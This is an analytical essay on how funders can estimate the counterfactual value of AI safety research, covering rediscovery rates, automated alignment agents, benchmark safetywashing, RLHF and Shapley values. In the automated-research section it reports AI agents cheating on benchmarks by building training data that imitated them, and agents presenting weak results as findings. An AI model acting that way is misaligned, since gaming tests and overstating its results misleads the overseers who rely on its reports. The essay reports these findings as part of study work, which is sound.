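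The two-year figure was invented. To replace it with evidence, an assessor can look at how often scientists independently make the same discovery. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, although critics attacked them for being imprecise about what counted as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), including those that only one person appears to have made. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many of his results unpublished. Later scientists made the same discoveries without knowing of his.

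If Merton was right, almost every researcher is eventually replaceable. But a list of discoveries that several people made independently leaves out the ones that only one person made. Newer studies try to count both kinds.

In a 1966 survey summarised by New Things Under the Sun, Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 American academics whether others had published their results first. 63% had been beaten to publication at some point in their careers, but only 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects at the time, the chance of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5%.

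Structural biology has better records because biologists who work out a protein's three-dimensional shape usually have to deposit it in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. The deposits are typically confidential until publication, so they show when two teams had finished similar work independently. In a 2020 version of their study, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found this for 2.9% of proteins. The final version, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein 2025), uses more than 1,600 such races between 1999 and 2017, by Kellogg Insight's (2025) count. The losing teams received 21% fewer citations. In a 2023 draft, Hill and Stein reported that losing made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish. The publication figure matters more for replaceability because a replacement for the winner's result already existed in these races, and losing seldom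 stopped the other team from publishing it.

Michaël Bikard used a computer program to find "idea twins", pairs of papers that later papers repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets, which suggests that the citing authors regard them as the same idea. The program found 10,927 pairs among about 29 million biomedical papers, so fewer than one paper in a thousand had a twin. This underestimates the true rate, because the program can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and three of the papers citing both are available in full. The collection is better suited to comparing what happens to twin ideas, which is why Bikard built it.

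New Things Under the Sun turns these rates into odds of rediscovery. If someone drops an idea, and the chance that another person publishes it is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, which the review considers possible for important ideas, it is only 12%. The same reasoning gives new figures for T's method, still assuming a critical date equally likely in any of the next ten years:

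| Chance per year that someone else publishes the method | Chance that nobody has by the critical date | Expected gain from T's work |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 88% | 0.127 points |
| 10% | 62% | 0.089 points |
| 40% | 19% | 0.028 points |

Assuming a two-year lead means assuming a roughly 40% chance of replacement each year, far above any rate in these studies.

The rate is probably higher for T than for a typical paper, though. A protein has one structure to find, but A and B could learn where their designs fail from many different tests, so somebody could replace T's method without rediscovering it. The studies also miss people who were halfway to a result and changed topic when they saw it in print.

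Important problems also attract more competitors. In her doctoral thesis, Stein (2021) reports that proteins that looked more promising in advance drew more teams, who finished faster and produced lower-quality structures. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many deposits as the median group. A funder who chooses a problem that everyone already considers important will therefore tend to choose one where the next team is close behind. But the next team's version may be worse because that team is hurrying. If so, the assessor should count the difference in quality as part of T's contribution.

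Ideas whose importance becomes obvious only afterwards are the most likely to stay missing for a long time. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the New York Times in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for 20 years, and that he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. We can't estimate from one anecdote how often this happens, but it shows that a large and able community can go without a useful result for decades.

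### Whether small fields are less replaceable

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, qualified his own claim in a way that matters for a small field. We know a discovery would have happened anyway when a second person made it, but we seldom know how many others tried and failed. He warned that if a funder puts fewer people on a problem to avoid duplication, the discovery may stop being inevitable, at least for a while.

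Suppose each group working on a problem has a 5% chance of solving it in any year. The chance that at least one group solves it within a year is 64% with 20 groups and about 10% with two. Someone who joins the work is therefore much harder to replace when there are two groups than when there are 20.

How replaceable a researcher is depends on how many people are working on the same problem, and even a small field can have most of its members on one problem. They read the same papers and agendas, so several teams may take on the obvious projects while other projects have none. People outside the field also count. If newcomers to interpretability really do keep reinventing methods from natural language processing, some of them were replaceable because other people had already developed those methods.

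Growth in the number of groups also shortens the lead. With two groups throughout, it takes ten years to reach a 64% chance that somebody has solved the problem. If the number of groups doubles every two years, it takes five. An assessor who assumes that a growing field will keep its current number of competitors will overestimate the lead.

None of the studies above measured replaceability in AI safety, but a funder can collect some evidence on it with little effort. It can count the similar proposals it has received in the past three years, and ask three researchers with the right skills whether they would take over the project if T dropped it. If they say no, the funder should ask why, because people may be leaving the problem alone because it isn't worth solving.

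Merton also thought that a duplicate could be useful. Scientists sometimes publish a finding that nobody notices, and a second, independent discovery makes it more likely that others will hear of it and believe it. If a second team's version of T's method raised the chance that A and B adopt it from 50% to 65%, the second version would add 0.0432 points without containing anything new. (Two teams that publish on the same day each look replaceable by the other, which is a puzzle about how to divide the credit.)

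### When AI agents do the research

The calculations so far assume that any replacement would come from people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could supply one. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to jailbreaks, and assigned five agents to each. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, with which two of the three authors are affiliated. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about 30 minutes and received a score on three to five benchmarks. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours. A separate program rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at general tasks.

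For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it because some attempts will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also gave some agents a human idea to start from, which didn't improve the results.

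For a new training method aimed at a failure that already has good benchmarks, the lead could now be very short. If any company could have used agents to find an equally good method within a month, T's lead would be one month, and the gain under the ten-year deadline would be about 0.0012 points. The lead would be longer if nobody thought to run the agents. The agents in the experiment also began by reading published work, so the experiment doesn't show that earlier work on methods was unnecessary.

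Tests become more valuable under these conditions. The agents could improve only what a benchmark measured, and people had chosen or built the benchmarks. When agents worked towards a single benchmark, their methods didn't generalise. A second or third test of the same failure, from a different source, may therefore be worth much more than it was when only people used it. A test for a failure that has none could be worth even more, because agents might use it to develop a working remedy within days, at about $4 an hour in model fees. But the test has to be hard to cheat on. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, such as building training data that imitated the benchmark.

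Agents have done much worse when they had to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent, also running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

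The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they first proposed closely resembled those of the original authors. But they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own automated reviews never recommended acceptance. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

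For an open-ended question, then, agents probably shorten the lead by speeding up the engineering, but the rest of the work remains. Suppose the rival team's two-year delay consists of 12 months of engineering and 12 months of deciding what to try and whether the results settle the question. If agents cut the engineering to two months, T's lead falls from 24 months to 14, and its value falls from 0.0288 points to 0.0168. T would lose less than half of its contribution, compared with almost all of it in the training-method case.

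Turning an open-ended question into one with a clear test is valuable for the same reason. It moves the question from the kind of research Kirgis and colleagues studied towards the kind Chen and colleagues studied. The commenter on Häggström's post made a related point in 2014. He thought the decisive step behind Google's use of the Perron–Frobenius theorem was formulating an interesting question, and that an AI system would be most useful if it could find such questions itself. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether agents can build good benchmarks, but if agents can, the lead on tests will shrink too.

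A fast replacement must also be sound to be useful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard for people to check, so automated work may contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. The paper presents this as an argument, not an experimental result. If the argument is correct, an assessor should count T's lead as ending when people have good reason to trust the replacement, which may be long after an agent produces it.

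Automation could also bring the critical date closer, because agents that speed up safety research may speed up the development of dangerous systems too. If T's lead shrinks from two years to one while the period in which the critical date could fall shrinks from ten years to five, the chance that the lead covers the date is still 20%, and the gain is still 0.0288 points. The lead loses value only if agents shorten it by a larger factor than they shorten that period.

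## Subtracting the harm that travels by the same routes

Once T publishes its test method, anybody can use it. Groups A and B use it to repair their safeguards, but a chatbot company might use it to make its product more reliable and increase sales. An attacker might use it to find dangerous requests that A's safeguard lets through, and a manager might treat a good score as permission to launch. The estimate so far covers only A and B. An assessor also has to include the effects of these other uses and, as with the benefit, compare them with what would have happened without T.

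### Capabilities externalities

A capabilities externality is a general increase in the power of AI systems that comes as a side effect of safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a researcher who wants a model to score better on some measure of safety. She can change the model so that only this score rises, or make the whole model more capable, which raises the safety score along with many others. The extra capability in the second case is the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't consider it good or bad in itself. A model that understands the world better is less likely to cause damage by accident, but more useful to someone who wants to cause it on purpose.

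They ask researchers to report both how much a method improves safety and how much it improves a measure that tracks general capability. Their example is anomaly detection in image classifiers. A common measure of detection is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen anomaly higher than a randomly chosen normal input. For capability, they use accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They plotted the two measures against each other and found that more accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting anomalies. A method that only raised accuracy moved a classifier along this trend, so it made the classifier no safer than ordinary progress would have. But they also found that researchers could improve detection without much change in accuracy.

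Suppose ordinary classifiers gain half a point of detection for every point of accuracy. A method that adds 4 points of accuracy and 3 of detection would then beat the trend by only 1 point. Reporting just the 3 points would make the safety gain look three times as large as it is.

Even with both numbers, nobody knows how many points of detection make up for a point of accuracy. That is one reason to follow Hendrycks and Mazeika's more cautious advice to avoid general capability gains altogether. Enabling research has the additional problem that T hasn't trained a model, so it has no accuracy figure to report. Any externality appears in the systems that A, B and the chatbot company build with the method, and the assessor needs both measurements for those systems.

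### Benchmarks that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks and Mazeika, checked whether existing safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They combined a dozen capability tests into one score for each of several dozen language models, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on that score. They concluded that "around half" of the safety benchmarks track general capability and the computing power used in training. The results below are for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

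| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to defeat its refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI (power score) | It seeks little power in text games | −0.46 |
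| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. On the same language test, two common measures of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had correlations with accuracy of 0.96 and 0.20. Ren and colleagues didn't cover anomaly detection because it had no well-established benchmark.

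A high correlation means that more capable models score better, not that work on the benchmark makes models more capable, so it doesn't measure the externality. The more direct harm is diverted effort. Researchers who spend three years on a problem that bigger models will fix anyway could have worked on one that bigger models will still have. Suppose T's method attracts 20 researchers from outside groups A and B who add nothing with it, and each gives up a project that would have lowered existential risk by 0.0003 percentage points. The loss is 0.006 points, about a fifth of T's 0.0288-point benefit.

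More recent studies have found a similar mixture. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks for the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning than with other measures of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

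Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, which tests whether models can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. R-Judge's main score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of safe records that models correctly labeled safe had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation was 0.85 when the team had tested just nine models. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, the correlation between safety and general capability was about 0.10. An assessor therefore has to check how strongly the particular score that a project's users will try to improve correlates with capability, preferably across 20 or more models.

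### The dispute over human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers the second rates highly. Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI as safety research. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose success brought a great deal of money and attention to AI.

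In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended RLHF research. He thought researchers would struggle to make progress on harder alignment problems until a basic solution was working. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also need many of the same components. As for the harm, his wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

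Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of this to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought they would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

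Part of this disagreement was a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added 2–5% to a total that large. But Christiano thought powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka expected the new money to go more directly into building powerful AI, and saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Both estimates are for the whole release, and RLHF was responsible for only part of its effect.

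| Question | Christiano | Habryka | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much better is a chatbot with RLHF than one trained on good example conversations? | Modestly | Much better, partly because it says fewer embarrassing things | Fact |
| Would somebody else have used RLHF by the time it mattered commercially? | Yes, or something equally good | Doubtful | Counterfactual |
| Would the rush of investment have come soon anyway? | Mostly | Much less of it | Counterfactual |

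A company could answer the first question by training the same model both ways, giving each version to similar users, and comparing how many came back and how often each version embarrassed the company. The commenters had only indirect evidence. Christiano cited comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, which had shown a real but modest difference. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he thought it had no commercial future. Christiano thought the problem was poor training rather than the lack of RLHF, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't.

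No experiment can settle the other two questions. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and he argued that the team would have used RLHF or found something as good without his involvement. Habryka objected that Schulman cared about safety too and might have dropped the idea if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted to see a team with no connection to Christiano that had developed RLHF. The only other AI company he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded.

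Another commenter argued that Christiano's work couldn't have been positive either way. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that a harmful effect still has to be weighed against the good ones. He is right about the logic, because replaceability shrinks both the benefit and the harm, though it may not shrink them equally. Christiano says his team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and that others would have developed it by the time it was. If so, safety researchers gained several years with the method while companies gained very little time.

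Christiano also gave the argument against his own work that he found most compelling. Most of the research that was supposed to build on RLHF didn't work well with models as small as GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop the method and done something else in the meantime. The early start would then have been worth much less to them.

One example Hendrycks and Mazeika give of safety work with a predictable externality is human feedback on everyday tasks, which also makes models more capable because users prefer smarter models. They use replaceability for a different purpose, to advise safety researchers to leave capability research to the many people already doing it. But if those people would soon have made the same advance, a safety researcher who makes it first does little harm. An assessor who uses replaceability to excuse an externality should apply it just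 as strictly to the safety benefit of the research.

### False reassurance

Some critics of RLHF worried instead that it teaches models to avoid behaviour that looks bad but leaves behaviour that only looks good, so people may stop looking for the underlying problem. Christiano answered that researchers can still study these faults in models trained without RLHF, and that if RLHF didn't exist, companies would hide the same faults with cruder methods.

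The danger is greatest when safeguards improve a little but confidence rises a lot. Suppose a company will launch a system once it believes the risk of catastrophe is below 2%. It believes, correctly, that the risk is 3%. A new safeguard lowers the true risk to 2.5%, but the system does so well on T's test that the company believes the risk is 1%, so the company launches. Without the test, it would have waited a year and launched with better safeguards and a true risk of 1.5%. The test therefore helped raise the risk by one percentage point, even though the safeguard works.

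R-Judge scores can easily mislead. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model that calls every record unsafe would score 0.690 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested. Somebody who chose a monitor by that score alone might pick one that can't tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that safety work could create a false sense of security and bring deployment forward. In 2022 they thought the more pressing problem was that many companies had no credible safety effort. Those companies probably weren't waiting for a test result before launching, so a good result couldn't do much harm there. The risk is higher at a company that has promised to launch only after its system passes certain tests. An assessor can ask that company what it would do if the system passed and what it would do if it failed, and T can publish an estimate of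 how many dangerous systems its test would miss.

### Misuse and faster science

People can also use published research to cause harm deliberately. If T publishes 1,000 requests that get past A's safeguard, A can repair the safeguard, but attackers can use the list against every company that still runs the old version. To estimate the harm, an assessor has to know what attackers could already do. Publishing tricks that already circulate freely online helps attackers very little, while publishing a recipe that only five laboratories know might help them a great deal.

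The most detailed estimate of this trade-off concerns biology. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy asked whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science. He estimated that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, because of its long-run effects on income and health. But faster science might also help someone engineer a deadly virus sooner. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who doubted that people could keep only the good results of science. Von Neumann wrote in 1955 that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", and that secrecy works for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that von Neumann's argument may not apply today, because giving safer technology a head start of several years could be quite valuable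 if AI is about to transform society.

In his model, Clancy assumes that biology will eventually advance enough for the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe to jump, and that faster science makes this happen sooner. He leaves out dangers from AI itself because companies outside the academic system drive most progress there. He based the size of the jump on a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, about half of them specialists and the rest superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median specialist gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 1.5%.

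If extinction is impossible, the benefits of faster science outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15% of people each year, or around 12 million at today's population. The specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts both implied far fewer deaths than that. Extinction changes the result because the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'. With the specialists' figure, the benefits outweigh the harm in one version of the model only if humanity's future is worth less than 100 years of present-day welfare.

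We can use that threshold to estimate roughly how much extinction risk science must also prevent when it speeds up, if we assume that the expected loss grows in proportion to the value of the future. If the future is worth 1,000 years of present-day welfare, the gains in income and health make up for only a tenth of the loss, so faster science would have to cancel nine tenths of the extinction risk it adds. With the superforecasters' risk, the threshold rises to about 14,000 years, so for the same future, science wouldn't have to cancel any of the added risk. But Bostrom's 10^16 future lives are worth more than 100 million years of welfare at today's population. If the future is worth that much, faster science must cancel more than 99.9% of the added risk, whichever group is right.

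Clancy discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth could shorten the dangerous period enough to make up for a higher risk in each year. But if AI will soon produce good defences against engineered viruses, delaying biology by even a few years could prevent a disaster altogether. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates. Research funded to reduce existential risk can't rely on gains in income and health to offset its side effects, so it has to lower the risk on balance.

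### Effects nobody can foresee

All these estimates include only effects that somebody has thought of. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that such effects are a tiny part of what our actions cause. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. Many generations later, this leads to the birth of Adolf Hitler. Almost anything we do can change who meets whom and which children they have, and those changes spread for as long as humanity lasts. Lenman concluded that we have hardly any idea which actions have the best consequences, so consequences can't be the main basis for deciding what is right.

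Greaves answered part of this in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping someone across the road could change the traffic and lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but walking past could do so just as easily. She calls this simple cluelessness. We have no more reason to expect disaster from one choice than from the other, so the unknown effects cancel when we compare expected values, even though the actual effects may be enormous.

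We face complex cluelessness when we have some reasons to think that one choice's distant effects tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think they tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. T's effect on the chatbot company is an example. A more reliable chatbot causes fewer accidents, and its success may persuade other companies to take testing seriously. But the chatbot also brings in money for building more powerful systems. Nobody can say with confidence which effect is larger, and because the reasons on each side don't mirror each other, the assessor can't assume that the effects cancel.

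An assessor can tell the two kinds of effect apart by asking whether each would be just as plausible if T didn't publish. A student might change her plans and have a grandson who starts a war whether or not T publishes, but the chatbot company is more likely to sell more if T does. The assessor may leave out the first kind of effect but has to include the second, even if only as a wide range. If the side effects could do anything from lowering the risk by 0.02 points to raising it by 0.05, the total effect of T's work lies between a reduction of 0.0488 points and an increase of 0.0212. The evidence gives no reason to favour the midpoint of that range, which is a reduction. Keeping the method secret also has effects nobody can foresee, so it isn't automatically the cautious choice.

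### T's break-even figure

Suppose T's only important side effect is that the chatbot company earns more and dangerous AI systems arrive sooner, and that an extra year of preparation would lower existential risk by 0.5 points. If T's work brings those systems forward by 22 days, compared with the other team publishing two years later, it adds about 0.03 points of risk. The benefit through A and B, after the same allowance for the other team, is 0.0288 points. T's work then raises the risk by about 0.001 points, even though it improves both groups' safeguards. The harm and benefit would be equal at about 21 days.

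This difference is too small to justify rejecting the project. If the chance that A and B adopt the method were 53% instead of 50%, the benefit would be slightly larger than the harm. But the example shows that an assessor who examines the benefit much more closely than the side effects may get the sign of the net effect wrong.

The assessor also has to subtract what would have happened anyway from both the benefit and the harm. It would be unfair to compare the adjusted harm with T's benefit before allowing for the other team, which was 0.144 points, almost five times as large. The right adjustment can still differ between the two. If the chatbot company would have built a similar test itself within six months, it gains only a quarter as much time from T's work. The harm then falls to about 0.0075 points, and the project lowers the risk by about 0.021 points overall.

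T could also give the method privately to A and B. The calculated benefit would stay the same, since all of it comes through those two groups, and the chatbot company would gain nothing unless the method leaked. But T would lose any benefit from safeguards that strangers might have built with the method.

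## Dividing credit among everyone who contributed

Suppose groups A and B both adopt T's method, nobody else would have supplied it, and it has no harmful side effects. Together the three teams lower the expected risk by 1.076 percentage points. Without T the reduction would have been 0.288 points smaller, so T's counterfactual impact is 0.288 points. The same comparison gives 0.776 for A and 0.276 for B. Each figure is correct, but they add up to 1.340 points, about a quarter more than the three teams achieved.

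Contributors' counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than what they achieved together. In *Shapley values* (2019), Nuño Sempere gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, we would still have got it from the other, so neither had any counterfactual impact.

### Counting a benefit more than once

In 2018 a complaint about such figures circulated in the effective altruism movement. A donor might hear about effective charities from one organisation, sign giving pledges with two others, follow the recommendations of a fourth and give $1,000. If each organisation spent $500 reaching her, each would report raising two dollars for every dollar spent, even though together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

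The standard reply is that all four reports are right, but adding them up is a mistake. To find one organisation's impact, we imagine a world without it but with the other three. To find their joint impact, we imagine a world without any of them. The individual impacts need not add up to the joint impact. If all four organisations were necessary, each made a difference of $1,000, and so did the four together.

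I find no fault in that logic, but a funder still has to know which comparison fits its decision. Suppose one group spends $6 on finding good charities and another spends $6 on advertising the findings. Together they raise $10, and neither would raise anything alone. If the research will go ahead regardless, paying for the advertising turns $6 into $10. If both groups depend on the same funder, that funder would spend $12 to raise $10, so it should support neither. But if it judged each application separately, assuming the other group's money was safe, it would wrongly approve both.

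### The Shapley value

When people want shares that add up to the total, they often use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine that the contributors join a project one at a time, in random order, and that each receives credit for whatever the total gains when they join. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. For contributor i among n contributors, it is

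φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other contributors, including the empty set. |S| is the number of contributors in S, and v(S) is what they would achieve without anyone else. The fraction with the factorials is the chance that exactly the members of S join before i.

T's method achieves nothing alone, because there is no safeguard to test. A alone lowers the risk by 0.6 points and B alone by 0.2. The pairs achieve 0.788 (A and B), 0.8 (T and A) and 0.3 (T and B). Three teams can join in six orders:

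| Order of joining | T adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, A, B | 0 | 0.800 | 0.276 |
| T, B, A | 0 | 0.776 | 0.300 |
| A, T, B | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.276 |
| A, B, T | 0.288 | 0.600 | 0.188 |
| B, T, A | 0.100 | 0.776 | 0.200 |
| B, A, T | 0.288 | 0.588 | 0.200 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.146** | **0.690** | **0.240** |

The averages add up to 1.076. T's credit is about half of its counterfactual impact because, under the formula, the team that made the method and the group that made the safeguard share the gain from combining their work.

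Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two contributors who would add the same amount to any group receive the same share.
- **Null player:** someone who never adds anything receives nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the same people contribute to two separate outcomes, each person's share of the combined outcome is the sum of their shares of the two.

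The null-player condition does not follow from the other three, although Sempere says it does. Dividing the credit equally meets the other three but still gives a share to someone who contributed nothing.

He argues for the rule with examples in which counterfactual figures seem unfair. Under the rule, Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus. In another example, a government builds vaccination clinics that few people visit until a charity sends out reminders. We may want to credit the charity with all the extra vaccinations because it came second. But if the charity had been ready to send reminders for years and the clinics had come second, we would want to credit the government. Each party's Shapley value is the same in both cases, so nobody can gain credit by waiting to go last.

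Suppose a second team publishes an identical method on the same day as T. Each team's counterfactual impact is zero, and each has a Shapley value of 0.049. Together they get 0.098 points, a third less than T would have got alone. The difference goes to A and B, whose shares rise to 0.722 and 0.256 because A and B no longer depend on a single team for the method. The two teams get less in total because the second method added nothing, though this may seem harsh when both did good work.

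### Shares as a guide to action

Choosing the project in which one's share of the credit is largest can save fewer lives. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit criticized a simple version of this approach, which divides the total equally among everyone who took part. In one of his cases, four people can save a hundred lives, but only if all of them join the rescue. One of the four could instead save fifty other people alone. By Philosophy Now's calculation, an equal share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so someone who followed the shares would leave to save the fifty, and fifty fewer people would be saved in total.

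Equal division can also make people join when they aren't needed. If four people are enough for the rescue and a fifth joins, each person gets credit for 20 lives. For the fifth person, that looks better than saving ten people elsewhere, although their help with the rescue saves nobody.

The Shapley value handles the case of the four rescuers better if we include what each could do alone. The person with the other option then has a Shapley value of 62.5 lives for joining, more than the fifty they could save alone, and the other three have 12.5 each. But the Shapley value can still mislead a funder. Suppose A and B will go ahead either way, and the money for T's grant could instead pay for an unrelated project that lowers the risk by 0.2 points. T's Shapley value is only 0.146, so the unrelated project looks better, but choosing it would give up a reduction of 0.288 points to gain one of 0.2.

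Elections are a popular test of these rules. Suppose the better candidate is worth $10 billion to the country and wins by a single vote, with 10 million supporters. An equal share is $1,000 per supporter, but the country would have lost the whole $10 billion if any one of them had stayed at home. Before the election, a voter with a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result can expect to do $1,000 worth of good. Critics of shares argue that a voter who accepts them should multiply the $1,000 share by this chance, get a hundredth of a cent and stay at home. This isn't quite fair, because the share has already divided the benefit among the voters, so a defender would use either the share or the chance, but not both.

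The critics have a better case when somebody can finish a project cheaply. Suppose a project will produce $1 billion of benefits if one more person, who would receive a billionth of the credit, takes an action that costs $2. That person's share is worth $1, so anyone who compared it with the cost would refuse, and the $1 billion would be lost.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) uses Parfit's argument to criticize the philosopher Leif Wenar. Wenar had asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy from malaria, since other people developed the bed nets and the boy's mother chose to use one. A commenter replied that Wenar seemed to be asking how to divide credit, while Parfit was asking how to decide what to do. I think the commenter is right. The donor can accept that the mother deserves much of the credit and still give the money because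 the boy would otherwise die.

### Whether maximising shares gives the best total

Sempere makes a stronger claim for Shapley values, that if everyone maximises their own Shapley value per dollar, the group will reach the best possible total. In his example, twenty people can each join a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or work alone on a project worth 10. Each person's counterfactual impact in the joint project is 100, so he expects people who maximise counterfactual impact to join it, for a total of 100. Each person's Shapley value in the joint project is only 5, so people who maximise Shapley value would work alone, for a total of 200.

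This is right if all twenty decide together. But suppose they are already in the joint project and one of them leaves because 10 is more than a Shapley value of 5. The project collapses, and unless the other nineteen find something else to do, the total falls from 100 to 10.

Counterfactual reasoning can also keep people out of the joint project. If the other nineteen are working alone, the twentieth would achieve nothing by joining a project that needs twenty people. So people who maximise counterfactual impact can get stuck in either arrangement, and they need to agree to switch together to get out of the worse one.

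*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* discusses a similar case, in which four rescuers could save a hundred people together or fifty each alone. If one person's departure would prompt the others to leave too, departing saves 200 people instead of 100. If the others will stay whatever happens, joining them saves 100 and leaving saves 50. (The essay gives 200 and 100 for the last case, which doesn't fit its own example.)

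Sempere also offers an informal proof. He treats every dollar as a separate contributor and assumes that projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar get funded first. This works if a dollar does the same amount of good wherever the other dollars go, but then Shapley values and counterfactual impacts are identical. If a dollar's value depends on where the others go, the rule can fail.

A commenter on David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample in which three groups can each spend 2 units on an attempt with a 50% chance of success. Success is worth a total of 8 units no matter how many groups succeed.

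| Groups that try | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
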